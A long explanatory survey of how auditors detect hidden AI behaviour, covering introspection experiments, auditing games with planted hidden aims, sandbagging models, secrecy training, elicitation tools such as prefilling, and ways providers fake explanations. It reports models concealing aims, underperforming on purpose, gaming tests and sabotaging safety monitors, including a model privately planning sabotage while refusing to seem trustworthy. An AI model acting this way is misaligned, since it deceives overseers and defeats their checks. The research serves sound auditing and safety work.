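| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% of trials | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven other released Claude models | Less often, with no clear link to capability | 0 in 100 trials |
| Variants trained to avoid refusals | Clearly more often than they raised false alarms in three cases | Often, for some variants |
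| Models with only the first stage of training | No more often than they raised false alarms | Fairly often |

Even for Opus 4.1, the lack of a report is weak evidence that no concept was injected. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials. If the model does not detect and name a concept, the chance that they injected one falls only from 50% to about 44%. A positive report is much more informative, since zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%.

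Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say "yes", and found that they did not increase the number of positive answers to unrelated questions. Random vectors were also harder to detect than concept vectors. The model detected them only at higher strengths, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised that concept. An auditor who does not know what state to ask about is closer to this situation.

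The successful replies also contained claims that nobody could check, such as the model's description of one injected thought as "overly intense". The experiment confirmed only that the model had detected something and named it correctly, and Lindsey warns that the other details may be made up.

A model's report can depend on an internal state and still mislead. In another experiment, Lindsey made Opus 4.1 say "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore drew on its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, but the reason it gave was false. This judgment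 depended most on a layer just past the middle of the network, whereas detecting injected thoughts depended most on one about two thirds of the way through. Success at one kind of self-report may therefore be weak evidence of success at another.

### How an injection becomes a report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a version that needs no judge. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token or "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model could not draw on earlier output. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

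| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These small models had an easier task than Opus 4.1, so their results do not show that they outperformed it. They did not have to name the concept, and the researchers tested each model on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials. Performance also depended on how the positions were labeled. Gemma found the right position 84% of the time when the labels were digits in order, but 39% when they were number words in random order. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 4 of 30 trials without an injection.

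Zou and colleagues then found 32 attention heads in each model that influenced whether it reported an injection at all. Attention heads move information between tokens. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the 32 "gate" heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model reported fewer positions, even if the later heads still carried the location.

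A model can thus answer "none" even though it contains information about the injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* mentions related evidence that a model may suppress an introspective signal that still shows in its token probabilities. An auditor with grey-box access might detect a state even when the model reports none.

Researchers disagree about whether detecting an injection amounts to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would detect injections reliably without monitoring anything else about the model's state. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly does count if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They also found that random vectors as large as the concept vectors did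 not produce correct positions, which rules out a simple size threshold as the explanation. For an auditor, the content of the report matters more than whether it counts as introspection, because a report that something is unusual is of limited use if the model cannot identify what it is.

Injections are also unlike anything a model encounters in normal use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise naturally, which offers some reassurance. But its models were trained for the task, and it leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

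### Asking a model to rate its state

Evaluators often ask models to rate their confidence or mood as a number. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probe readings in *Don't Ask*. They studied eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion weights and had each model hold 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left these questions out of the continuing conversation, so earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

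The probes were trained to detect the same four states. Martorell and Bianchi took one probe reading during the model's last reply before the rating question and another at the start of its answer to that question. Even in the combinations of model and state where ratings and probes clearly agreed, the earlier reading accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the later one. During a conversation, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose.

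Asking the model to rate its feelings shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point after the user's real next message. Asking about the length of the last reply caused an equally large shift, so the effect is not specific to questions about feelings. An auditor who interrupts a conversation to ask for a rating may therefore get a number that describes the model after the interruption rather than before it.

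Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings did depend on something internal. But the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the state being rated in only 9 of the 32, and chance would give about 8. A model's rating of its interest might therefore reflect its happiness or focus just as much. Larger models did no better on this measure.

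There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. The later probe reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so we should expect some agreement between them. The probes may also detect the mood of the text rather than a separate state of the model. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading models. Martorell and Bianchi nevertheless conclude that nobody should use a self-report to measure a state unless it has been shown to track that state as it was before the question was asked.

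### Reports that researchers can check exactly

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts recorded during their own computation. These reports can be checked, whereas nobody can look up the true value of a model's "happiness". Many current models contain groups of smaller networks, called experts, and a router in each layer sends every token to a few of them. Geiping asked questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

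Geiping compares a model's observation of its own internal states to proprioception, the sense by which people know the position of their limbs, and sets three conditions for it. The state must exist independently of the report and be open to checking. It must not be directly visible in the text. When the state changes naturally, the report must change too, even if the text stays the same.

Training changes the weights and therefore the routing, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be correct. Geiping took each correct answer from the same run of the model that produced the report. With answers recorded earlier, the model could have improved only by guessing from the text. Models from several families learned to report their routing well above chance. The main model also learned to report which other tokens it had considered and how uncertain its predictions were, but not what share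 of the routing went to the leading expert.

Rounding errors made it possible to test the third condition. When two experts are almost tied, rounding can change which one wins depending on whether the computer processes a conversation alone or with others, so the same text can produce different states. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but it identified the winner no better than chance. In another test, Geiping changed the routing artificially, and the models named the new expert more often than chance, except when that expert was chosen completely at random. The reports therefore seem to depend partly on the actual routing, but they miss differences as small as those caused by rounding.

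### What an auditor can learn from queries alone

A transcript cannot show whether a model's report is grounded in its internal states. One variant of Opus 4 sometimes claimed to detect a thought about an apple when nothing had been injected. If Lindsey had injected "apple", a correct report could have used the same words, and only the record of what Lindsey had done to the activations would distinguish the two.

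An auditor who can only query the model can refute some reports, as Comșa and Shanahan did with the claim about reading a poem aloud. The auditor can also test reports about settings that users control, such as temperature. But an auditor would most like to rely on the model's word about hidden states, and to establish that a report depends on a hidden state, the auditor has to change the activations.

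An auditor with de facto white-box access could choose the concepts and control trials and run the injections on the developer's machines. A good result would show that the model can report states of the kind tested. To check whether it did so on a particular occasion during the audit, the auditor would still need the activations from that conversation.

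## Who finds a hidden behaviour when auditors have different access?

Auditors usually care more about whether a model is hiding something than about its passing internal states. To test which kind of access helps most in finding out, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a hidden behaviour in a test model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. They can then compare investigators who only query the model with others who also search its training data, read its activations or train it further.

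### Four teams and one hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) described a game that inspired several later ones. The game concerned reward models, which imitate human judgements to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers generated documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell users to see a doctor.

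The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones it read about during a conversation. It had therefore acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had about a day to look for anything concerning. They then had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A team won if it named the true cause and more than 90% of the errors. The hours in the table are the time a team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional errors.

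| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd replies, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Odd replies, then searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No discovery | More than 70 |

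Team 4 never found the cause and listed fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. Its failure is not strong evidence for giving auditors the weights, because Team 3 had the weights and used the model only as a black box. Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's reply as a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some of them referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found one of the documents by searching for a fictional person's name. Both teams studied the model by querying it, but only Team 3 could search the training data.

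Team 1 might not have needed the weights either. One of its researchers looked at which features were active on a sentence saying that the assistant "exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and, after inspecting almost 200 of them, found one that led to the planted documents. Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity in meaning and doesn't use the audited model. One of the planted documents ranked 20th, although only one in 10,000 of the texts was planted.

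The 1.5-hour figure also partly reflects how the teams were formed. The organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but one member solved the game before most of the others were awake, so they split the team in two. Team 1 included that member, and Team 2 consisted of everyone who had not seen the solution. The difference between 1.5 and 31 hours is therefore weak evidence of how long such an audit usually takes.

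Semantic search usually failed when it started from a recipe with misplaced chocolate rather than a description of a misbehaving AI, but sparse autoencoder features still pointed to the documents. Two relevant features were also active at the start of the assistant's turn in more than 90% of ordinary conversations, which suggests that the activations contained information about the aim. However, the researchers established this after the game, when they knew which features mattered.

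Team 4 could in principle have won by asking the model. When asked about the Oxford study by name, the model describes it and lists all 52 errors, but Team 4 did not know the study existed. The team did get a hint when the model, asked to rate its own sycophancy (its tendency to say what pleases) from 1 to 10, gave an average rating of 8.5. But the team could not rule out simpler explanations, such as the developer having trained each odd habit directly. The training data would have helped rule that out, because they contained no examples of some of the habits.

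Some black-box methods that worked on this model depended on its limited ability to keep a secret. When Marks and colleagues had it continue a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant, 11.4% of the continuations revealed key information about the reward-model errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and found that secrecy training reduced this rate to almost zero. One sparse autoencoder feature still activated wherever the model exploited an error. This is evidence for white-box access, but nobody ran a blind game with the new model. The feature also activates on chemistry and other technical text, so an investigator might have ignored it.

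### Models that hide what they can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners about sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger, which let the organisers prove that the models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The investigators had to identify the sandbagging models, and they had a small trusted model for comparison.

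In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes, but they could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct solutions per test. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training the models | With training |
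|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. They may have exaggerated their confidence, since the rules rewarded figures of at least 90% for sandbaggers and at most 50% for innocent models. Training access helped more than the increase from one to two suggests. With it, the investigators corrected their verdicts on Cedar and Maple, but they changed a right answer to a wrong one on Oak.

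The first phase used both black-box and white-box methods, and the white-box evidence was better than the investigators' verdicts. Probes for deception gave clearly higher readings on Cedar than on the trusted model across many tests. But they also gave false alarms on other models, and the investigators could not establish what the probes were detecting. They relied on transcripts and prompting instead, and named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. Yew, which they considered almost certainly guilty, was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected more from what looked like a larger model, so its ordinary mistakes seemed deliberate.

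Questioning the models did not help the investigators identify the sandbaggers. They chatted with the models and tried to trick them into incriminating themselves, but an analysis after the game found that the sandbaggers did not incriminate themselves any more often than the other models. The sandbaggers may not have represented themselves as underperforming, in which case they had no such information to reveal.

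Training a model on a single correct solution to a test worked best in the second phase. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its trigger. It would also have exposed Oak, but the investigators ran out of time before they could try it. The researchers found only afterwards that it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where Oak sandbagged.

Models that weren't holding back sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the trusted model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. A rise in the score therefore doesn't prove that a model was holding back. It also doesn't measure how much a model was holding back, since Oak's trigger restored only 13 points of performance.

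This ambiguity matters little if the auditor only wants to know what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, the auditor can train it on a correct example and use the higher score, whatever caused the rise. The auditor needs a correct example for each kind of task, because training Oak on other tests did not restore its performance on the one where it sandbagged. But to claim that the model was deceiving its testers, the auditor has to distinguish sandbagging from ordinary underperformance, which the investigators in this game could not do reliably.

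Taylor and colleagues had earlier run a trial game with models that were easier to catch. With 40 person-hours and only black-box methods, the investigators identified one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations. How well auditors do with black-box access can thus depend on how well the models hide their behaviour.

### One investigator and 56 models

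Human investigators cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, and few people are available to play. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from flattering every user to favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of the model, two on example conversations that showed the behaviour and two on documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for the others.

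The confession rates show how much such training can damage self-reports. Sheshadri and colleagues put a fixed set of probing prompts to the models before and after secrecy training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessions before secrecy training | After the stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| From example conversations | About 9% | About 1% |
| From documents describing it | About 51% | About 2% |

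Models that had read a description of their behaviour probably confessed so much more often because they could repeat the description. The 9% is more surprising because those models had seen only examples. The researchers call this result a demonstration of introspection, but by Lindsey's criteria they would also have to show that an internal state caused the confessions.

The behaviours themselves survived the secrecy training. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and asks the model about it once. If models with the behaviour admit it 51% of the time and models without it never claim to have it, a denial lowers the probability to 33%. If the admission rate is 2%, a denial lowers the probability only to 49.5%.

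The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could still learn a good deal by watching what the models did. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each run it named ten candidate behaviours, and the researchers counted the run as successful if any of them was right. With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, slightly below the roughly 37% reported in the researchers' first announcement. It almost always found behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery.

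Three tools raised the success rate above 50%. All of them had another model write up to 100 varied inputs at once and returned the replies to the agent:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant, reached 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the tool writes the first words of the model's reply, reached 51.6%.

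These tools count as black-box, but an ordinary chat interface does not let users write part of the model's reply or remove the formatting that prompts it to act as an assistant. An external auditor would often need the developer's permission to use them. The developer could give that permission without revealing any weights or activations, and judging by these results, the tools would help the auditor more than the white-box tools did.

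The white-box tools included steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. The table shows the average change in the success rate when the agent had one of these tools in addition to chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder secrecy training | Stronger secrecy training |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 percentage points | −3.5 percentage points |
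| From example conversations | Almost no change | −3.8 percentage points |

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. Even there, the agent averaged 46.9% success with them, compared with 86.6% with the best black-box tool. The hardest targets were models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training. On these, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

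The results differed greatly between behaviours, which is not visible in the averages. One model was sceptical about AI regulation when a user discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the black-box tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. User sampling, which makes the model write messages as a user, did help. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed whom it treated differently. With this tool the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

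### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Several tools that did well on this check barely improved the agent's results or made them worse. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often made poor use of its tools. It never used simple text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Having another model write many varied inputs therefore helped mostly because the agent made better use of the same access. Without that help, the three black-box tools did no better than chat.

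Tools could also distract the agent. One tool steered the models towards honesty, but the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%. An auditor who relies on confessions therefore risks being misled by false ones as well as missing behaviours that the model does not confess. In other runs, the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditing tool. It then questioned the model directly only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

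Finally, the agent sometimes saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features came close to revealing this, since they referred to the format of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the model an impossible task. The agent also misread black-box evidence when it took summaries of another model's rising enthusiasm as a sign of sycophancy.

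A low score for a white-box tool may therefore reflect the agent more than the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and today's leading models are much more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5. But better agents would also use black-box tools better, so it is unclear which kind of access would gain more.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the auditor a narrower task. They trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, but would not reveal the instruction. A third behaved as if it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model that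 knew what sort of secret to look for.

The table shows the results for prompts meant to make the models reveal their secrets. For the word and the gender, the figures are the share of correct guesses. For the instruction, they are scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the best of five guesses matched it.

| Secret | Reply alone | Best white-box method | Best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
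| An encoded instruction | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| The user's gender | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

The best black-box method in all three settings was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. In one example, the assistant refuses to reveal its secret but invites a guess, and the model completes a user reply that begins "Yes, it's:". Prefilling the assistant's reply worked almost as well when the secret was the instruction or the gender. As in AuditBench, these methods need more than an ordinary chat interface.

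The white-box figures also overstate how well an auditor would do, because each comes from the tool that did best for that secret. With descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, the auditor guessed the gender correctly 87.0% of the time but scored only 26.3 for the encoded instruction. With a method that finds the words most similar to a model's activations, the auditor scored 52.2 for the instruction but guessed the gender correctly only 57.9% of the time, not far above chance. An auditor who does not know which tool suits a secret would have to try several and decide which results to believe.

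Cywiński and colleagues explain why white-box tools can also fail when the auditor asks direct questions. A model can refuse to name its secret word without representing the word internally, so the activations during a refusal may not contain it. White-box tools did much better when the model was doing its normal task. When the model was giving hints, the auditor guessed the word from the text 42.1% of the time, and the best white-box method raised this to 85.1%. For the gender, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 85.4%. An auditor with access to activations should therefore record them while the model is doing the task in which it might use the secret, as well as while it is answering questions about itself.

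### Weights, data, time and skill

Marks and colleagues' game provides the best evidence for the value of training data, since all three winning teams found the planted documents and Team 4, which had no data to search, failed. Team 4 did not fail for lack of time, because it spent at least seven times as many hours as Team 3. Skill might explain part of the failure, since Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and the teams differed in size and background. Only one team had Team 4's level of access, so the game cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the people.

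No team had the weights without the data, so the game also can't show how well auditors would have done with the weights alone. The sandbagging investigators had roughly that access in their first phase and did badly, but their task was different. Lamerton and Roger also found that checking training data worked better than querying when they looked for planted loyalties.

The strongest case for access to the weights comes from fine-tuning rather than from reading activations. No prompt reliably restored the sandbaggers' performance, but training on a single example did. The investigators also had more time in the second phase of that game, so access was not the only thing that changed. But they changed their verdict on Cedar because of the training results, and more hours of prompting would probably not have led them to do so.

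AuditBench separates these influences best, because the same agent investigated every model with the same limit on how much text it could write. Its results suggest that skill can matter more than the level of access. Having another model write varied inputs raised the success rate of text completion by about 23 points without any new access to the audited model. Adding a white-box tool raised success by 6.7 points on average in the most favourable case.

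A later game at Anthropic shows the value of a skilled reader even more clearly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by disabling safety monitors in code they were supposed to repair, but did not train them to hide it. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of these models and for each of two models that were not saboteurs. Its overall scores and summaries flagged only one saboteur, because many milder problems obscured the clear cases of sabotage. A researcher experienced in such audits read the most suspicious transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

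That game did not compare levels of access, but it shows that an auditor can catch a model without analysing its activations if the model makes no effort to hide. The researcher did have some evidence that outsiders often lack, including the model's reasoning. In one transcript, an employee pressured a model to release another AI model without authorisation. The first model checked the rules and correctly refused, but it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that refusing might earn it trust if this was a test. An auditor who saw only the reply would have counted it as good behaviour.

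### Planted and natural behaviours

Researchers planted the behaviours in all these experiments, and how they did so may have determined which kind of access looked best. Claude 3.5 Haiku's aim was unusually easy to find in its training data because the documents stated it outright. An aim that arises unplanned from many small influences may not appear in any document, and Marks and colleagues expect keyword searches to be of little use in such cases. Their model and half of those in AuditBench were also trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, which made it easier for black-box methods to get them to describe it.

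White-box methods may also have had an unrealistic advantage. Training a model briefly on a narrow set of examples can leave a strong, simple trace in its activations. In an earlier version of the secret-knowledge study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models on little besides the secret word and refusals to reveal it, and white-box methods were unrealistically good at finding the word. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the best white-box score on direct questions was only 4.1%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that AuditBench may have the same problem, since its models also learned their behaviours through narrow training. If so, white-box tools did poorly there despite the advantage.

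Other choices made the experiments harder than many real audits. The researchers trained most of the models to resist questioning, whereas a model with an ordinary fault may have no motive or training to conceal it. The confession rates before secrecy training are a better guide to such cases, but they differed so much between the two kinds of training that they give little basis for prediction. The sandbagging models had also learned directly from training when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that decides for itself to sandbag might reveal the decision in its chain of thought. But its full performance might be harder to restore, since it could perform well on whatever it recognises as training and hold back elsewhere.

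The results also depend on the age of the models, most of which derive from systems released in 2024. Prefilling was among the best black-box methods in both AuditBench and the secret-knowledge study, but Marks and colleagues warn that it may stop working once models become better at correcting themselves mid-reply. When Slocum and colleagues reproduced the Hugging Face incident, they showed that queries can also find natural behaviours in newer models. But they already knew what to look for, and Team 4 had failed because it lacked that knowledge.

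## What is an explanation worth if the model or its developer wants to mislead?

Researchers train the test models in auditing games to keep secrets. A developer could use the same training to protect a product, and a model with a hidden aim might conceal it without being trained to. An auditor who asks such a model about itself will usually get a denial.

### How much a denial should count

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models hide something, and that 1% of the innocent ones falsely confess when asked. If 51% of the guilty models confess, 49 guilty models and 891 innocent ones deny hiding anything. A denial then lowers the auditor's suspicion that a model is guilty from 10% to about 5% (49 in 940). If only 2% of the guilty models confess, 98 of them deny it, and a denial lowers the suspicion only to about 9.9% (98 in 989). Sheshadri and colleagues measured confession rates of roughly 51%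 before secrecy training and 2% after it, in models that had learned from descriptions.

| Guilty models that confess | Chance of guilt after a denial | Chance of guilt after a confession |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5.2% | 85% |
| 2% | 9.9% | 18% |

Secrecy training also makes confessions less informative, because the 9 false ones now outnumber the 2 true ones. The 1% rate of false confessions is an assumption, but false confessions do occur. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained student models to imitate teachers with planted behaviours and then questioned the students. One student whose teacher had no planted behaviour still gave a specific, worrying "confession" about maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details were largely determined by the question.

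An auditor rarely knows whether a developer has trained a model to keep secrets. If the auditor considers both confession rates in the table equally likely, one denial should lower their suspicion to about 7.6%.

Repeating a question may add little evidence. If each guilty model had an independent 51% chance of confessing each time it was asked, ten denials would reduce the probability that a model is guilty from 10% to about 0.01%. But if 51% of guilty models always confess, the rest never do, and innocent models are just as consistent, the probability stays at about 5% after the first denial. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. The students' confession rates varied greatly with the planted behaviour, which suggests that some secrets are harder to extract however often the auditor asks. The rates also varied with the wording of the question, so asking differently helps more than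 repeating the question. After secrecy training, an auditor would need about 70 independent denials to learn as much as from one denial before the training.

### The bouncer problem

A developer who controls both a system's decisions and its explanations can mislead people even if the system has no aims of its own. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a developer to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. Those he rejects can check that their shoes are white, but they cannot tell from their own case whether he rejects everyone in white shoes.

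Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a provider can always do this for a single decision. It divides the features of each input into legitimate ones, such as shoes, and forbidden ones, such as skin colour. Then, for each request, it does the following:

1. It makes the decision using any features it likes.
2. It constructs a substitute classifier that uses only legitimate features and makes the same decision in this case.
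3. It explains the substitute's decision instead of its own.

A suitable substitute always exists because it has to match only one decision. For yes-or-no decisions, half of all possible classifiers that use only legitimate features would match it.

An auditor can expose a false explanation by comparing two decisions. Suppose a club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise and gives the disguise as the reason. If a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in, the disguise cannot be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, meaning two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions. They prove that such a pair exists if and only if the decisions depend on a forbidden feature. Finding such a pair therefore proves the lie, but the auditor would have to try every input to be sure that none exists.

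To see how rare these pairs are, they trained neural networks to assess credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They then replaced a customer's employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status (a single feature in the data) with another customer's. This changed the assessment in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They calculated that a user who wants 99% confidence would have to test 160 pairs when changing all four features and 2,555 when changing only sex and marital status.

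Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that detection is hard in practice and add that a provider could block users who send too many queries. That is a serious obstacle for a rejected customer, but a regulator with guaranteed access could easily send a few thousand queries, provided that the same system answers them.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A provider can also prepare one misleading explanation that fits many decisions. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it classified as high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model but treated the sexes more equally. The best list agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions and had a gap of 5.8 points. A company could present this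 list as an explanation of its model.

It was even easier to make individual decisions look fair. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the model had classified as low earners. In each case, the model treated men and women with similar data unequally. For every woman, the researchers found a set of rules that gave her the same classification but showed no gap between those men and women. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) showed that such explanations can also fit new cases and other models, which makes them hard to detect. But an auditor who can query the model does not have to detect them, because the auditor can calculate the 13-point gap from the model's own decisions.

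Auditors can also generate explanations themselves. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, make altered copies of an input and estimate from the model's outputs how much each feature contributed. The altered copies often look unlike real data, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this with a separate classifier for each tool. Both classifiers were designed to judge Florida defendants purely by race when an input looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked altered. When each tool was applied to the classifier built to fool it, LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant tested, and for 84% of defendants, SHAP no longer ranked race first. The trick failed when a classifier could not tell altered inputs from real ones, so auditors can protect themselves by making their test inputs realistic.

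### How honest explanations shorten an audit

If the provider is truthful, explanations can save an auditor a lot of work. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculate how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a classifier uses a particular feature, such as gender. One of their results is for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. It uses counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision.

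Suppose a lender approves applicants for whom 3a + 4b is at least 36. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 11. The nearest approved point is a = 4 and b = 6, so the explanation is "raise a by 3 and b by 4". The shortest route to the threshold always changes the features in proportion to their weights, so b would not change if it had no weight. An auditor can therefore tell from one truthful explanation whether the lender uses b.

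Explanations also help with decision trees, which apply a series of tests to each input. The explanation lists the tests that led to the decision. For one tree trained on census data, an auditor with these explanations needed 11 queries on average to discover that the tree used gender. Trying random pairs of inputs took 248 queries.

Yadav and colleagues also consider providers that lie. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations are not, the auditor can submit the changed input and see whether the decision changes. Verifying that no smaller change would have been enough is much harder. In another type of explanation, the provider claims that the decision is the same throughout a range of inputs. Estimating how often that is true to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Testing random pairs of inputs instead takes on the order of 100 queries if 1% of pairs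 would reveal that the classifier uses the feature. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors to do without explanations of this type when the provider is likely to lie. The auditor cannot tell if the decisions and explanations all come from a different model, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider could hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

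### What carries over to language models

The bouncer problem applies to language models because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works. A language model can produce a false reason without a substitute classifier.

Incoherent pairs of replies are useful here too. Mayne and colleagues in effect found one when GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening, then abandoned it after they swapped the men and the women. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so two conflicting replies prove little. Suppose a hiring model rejects one applicant 50% of the time and another, identical except for age, 60% of the time. An auditor would need nearly 400 replies about each applicant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

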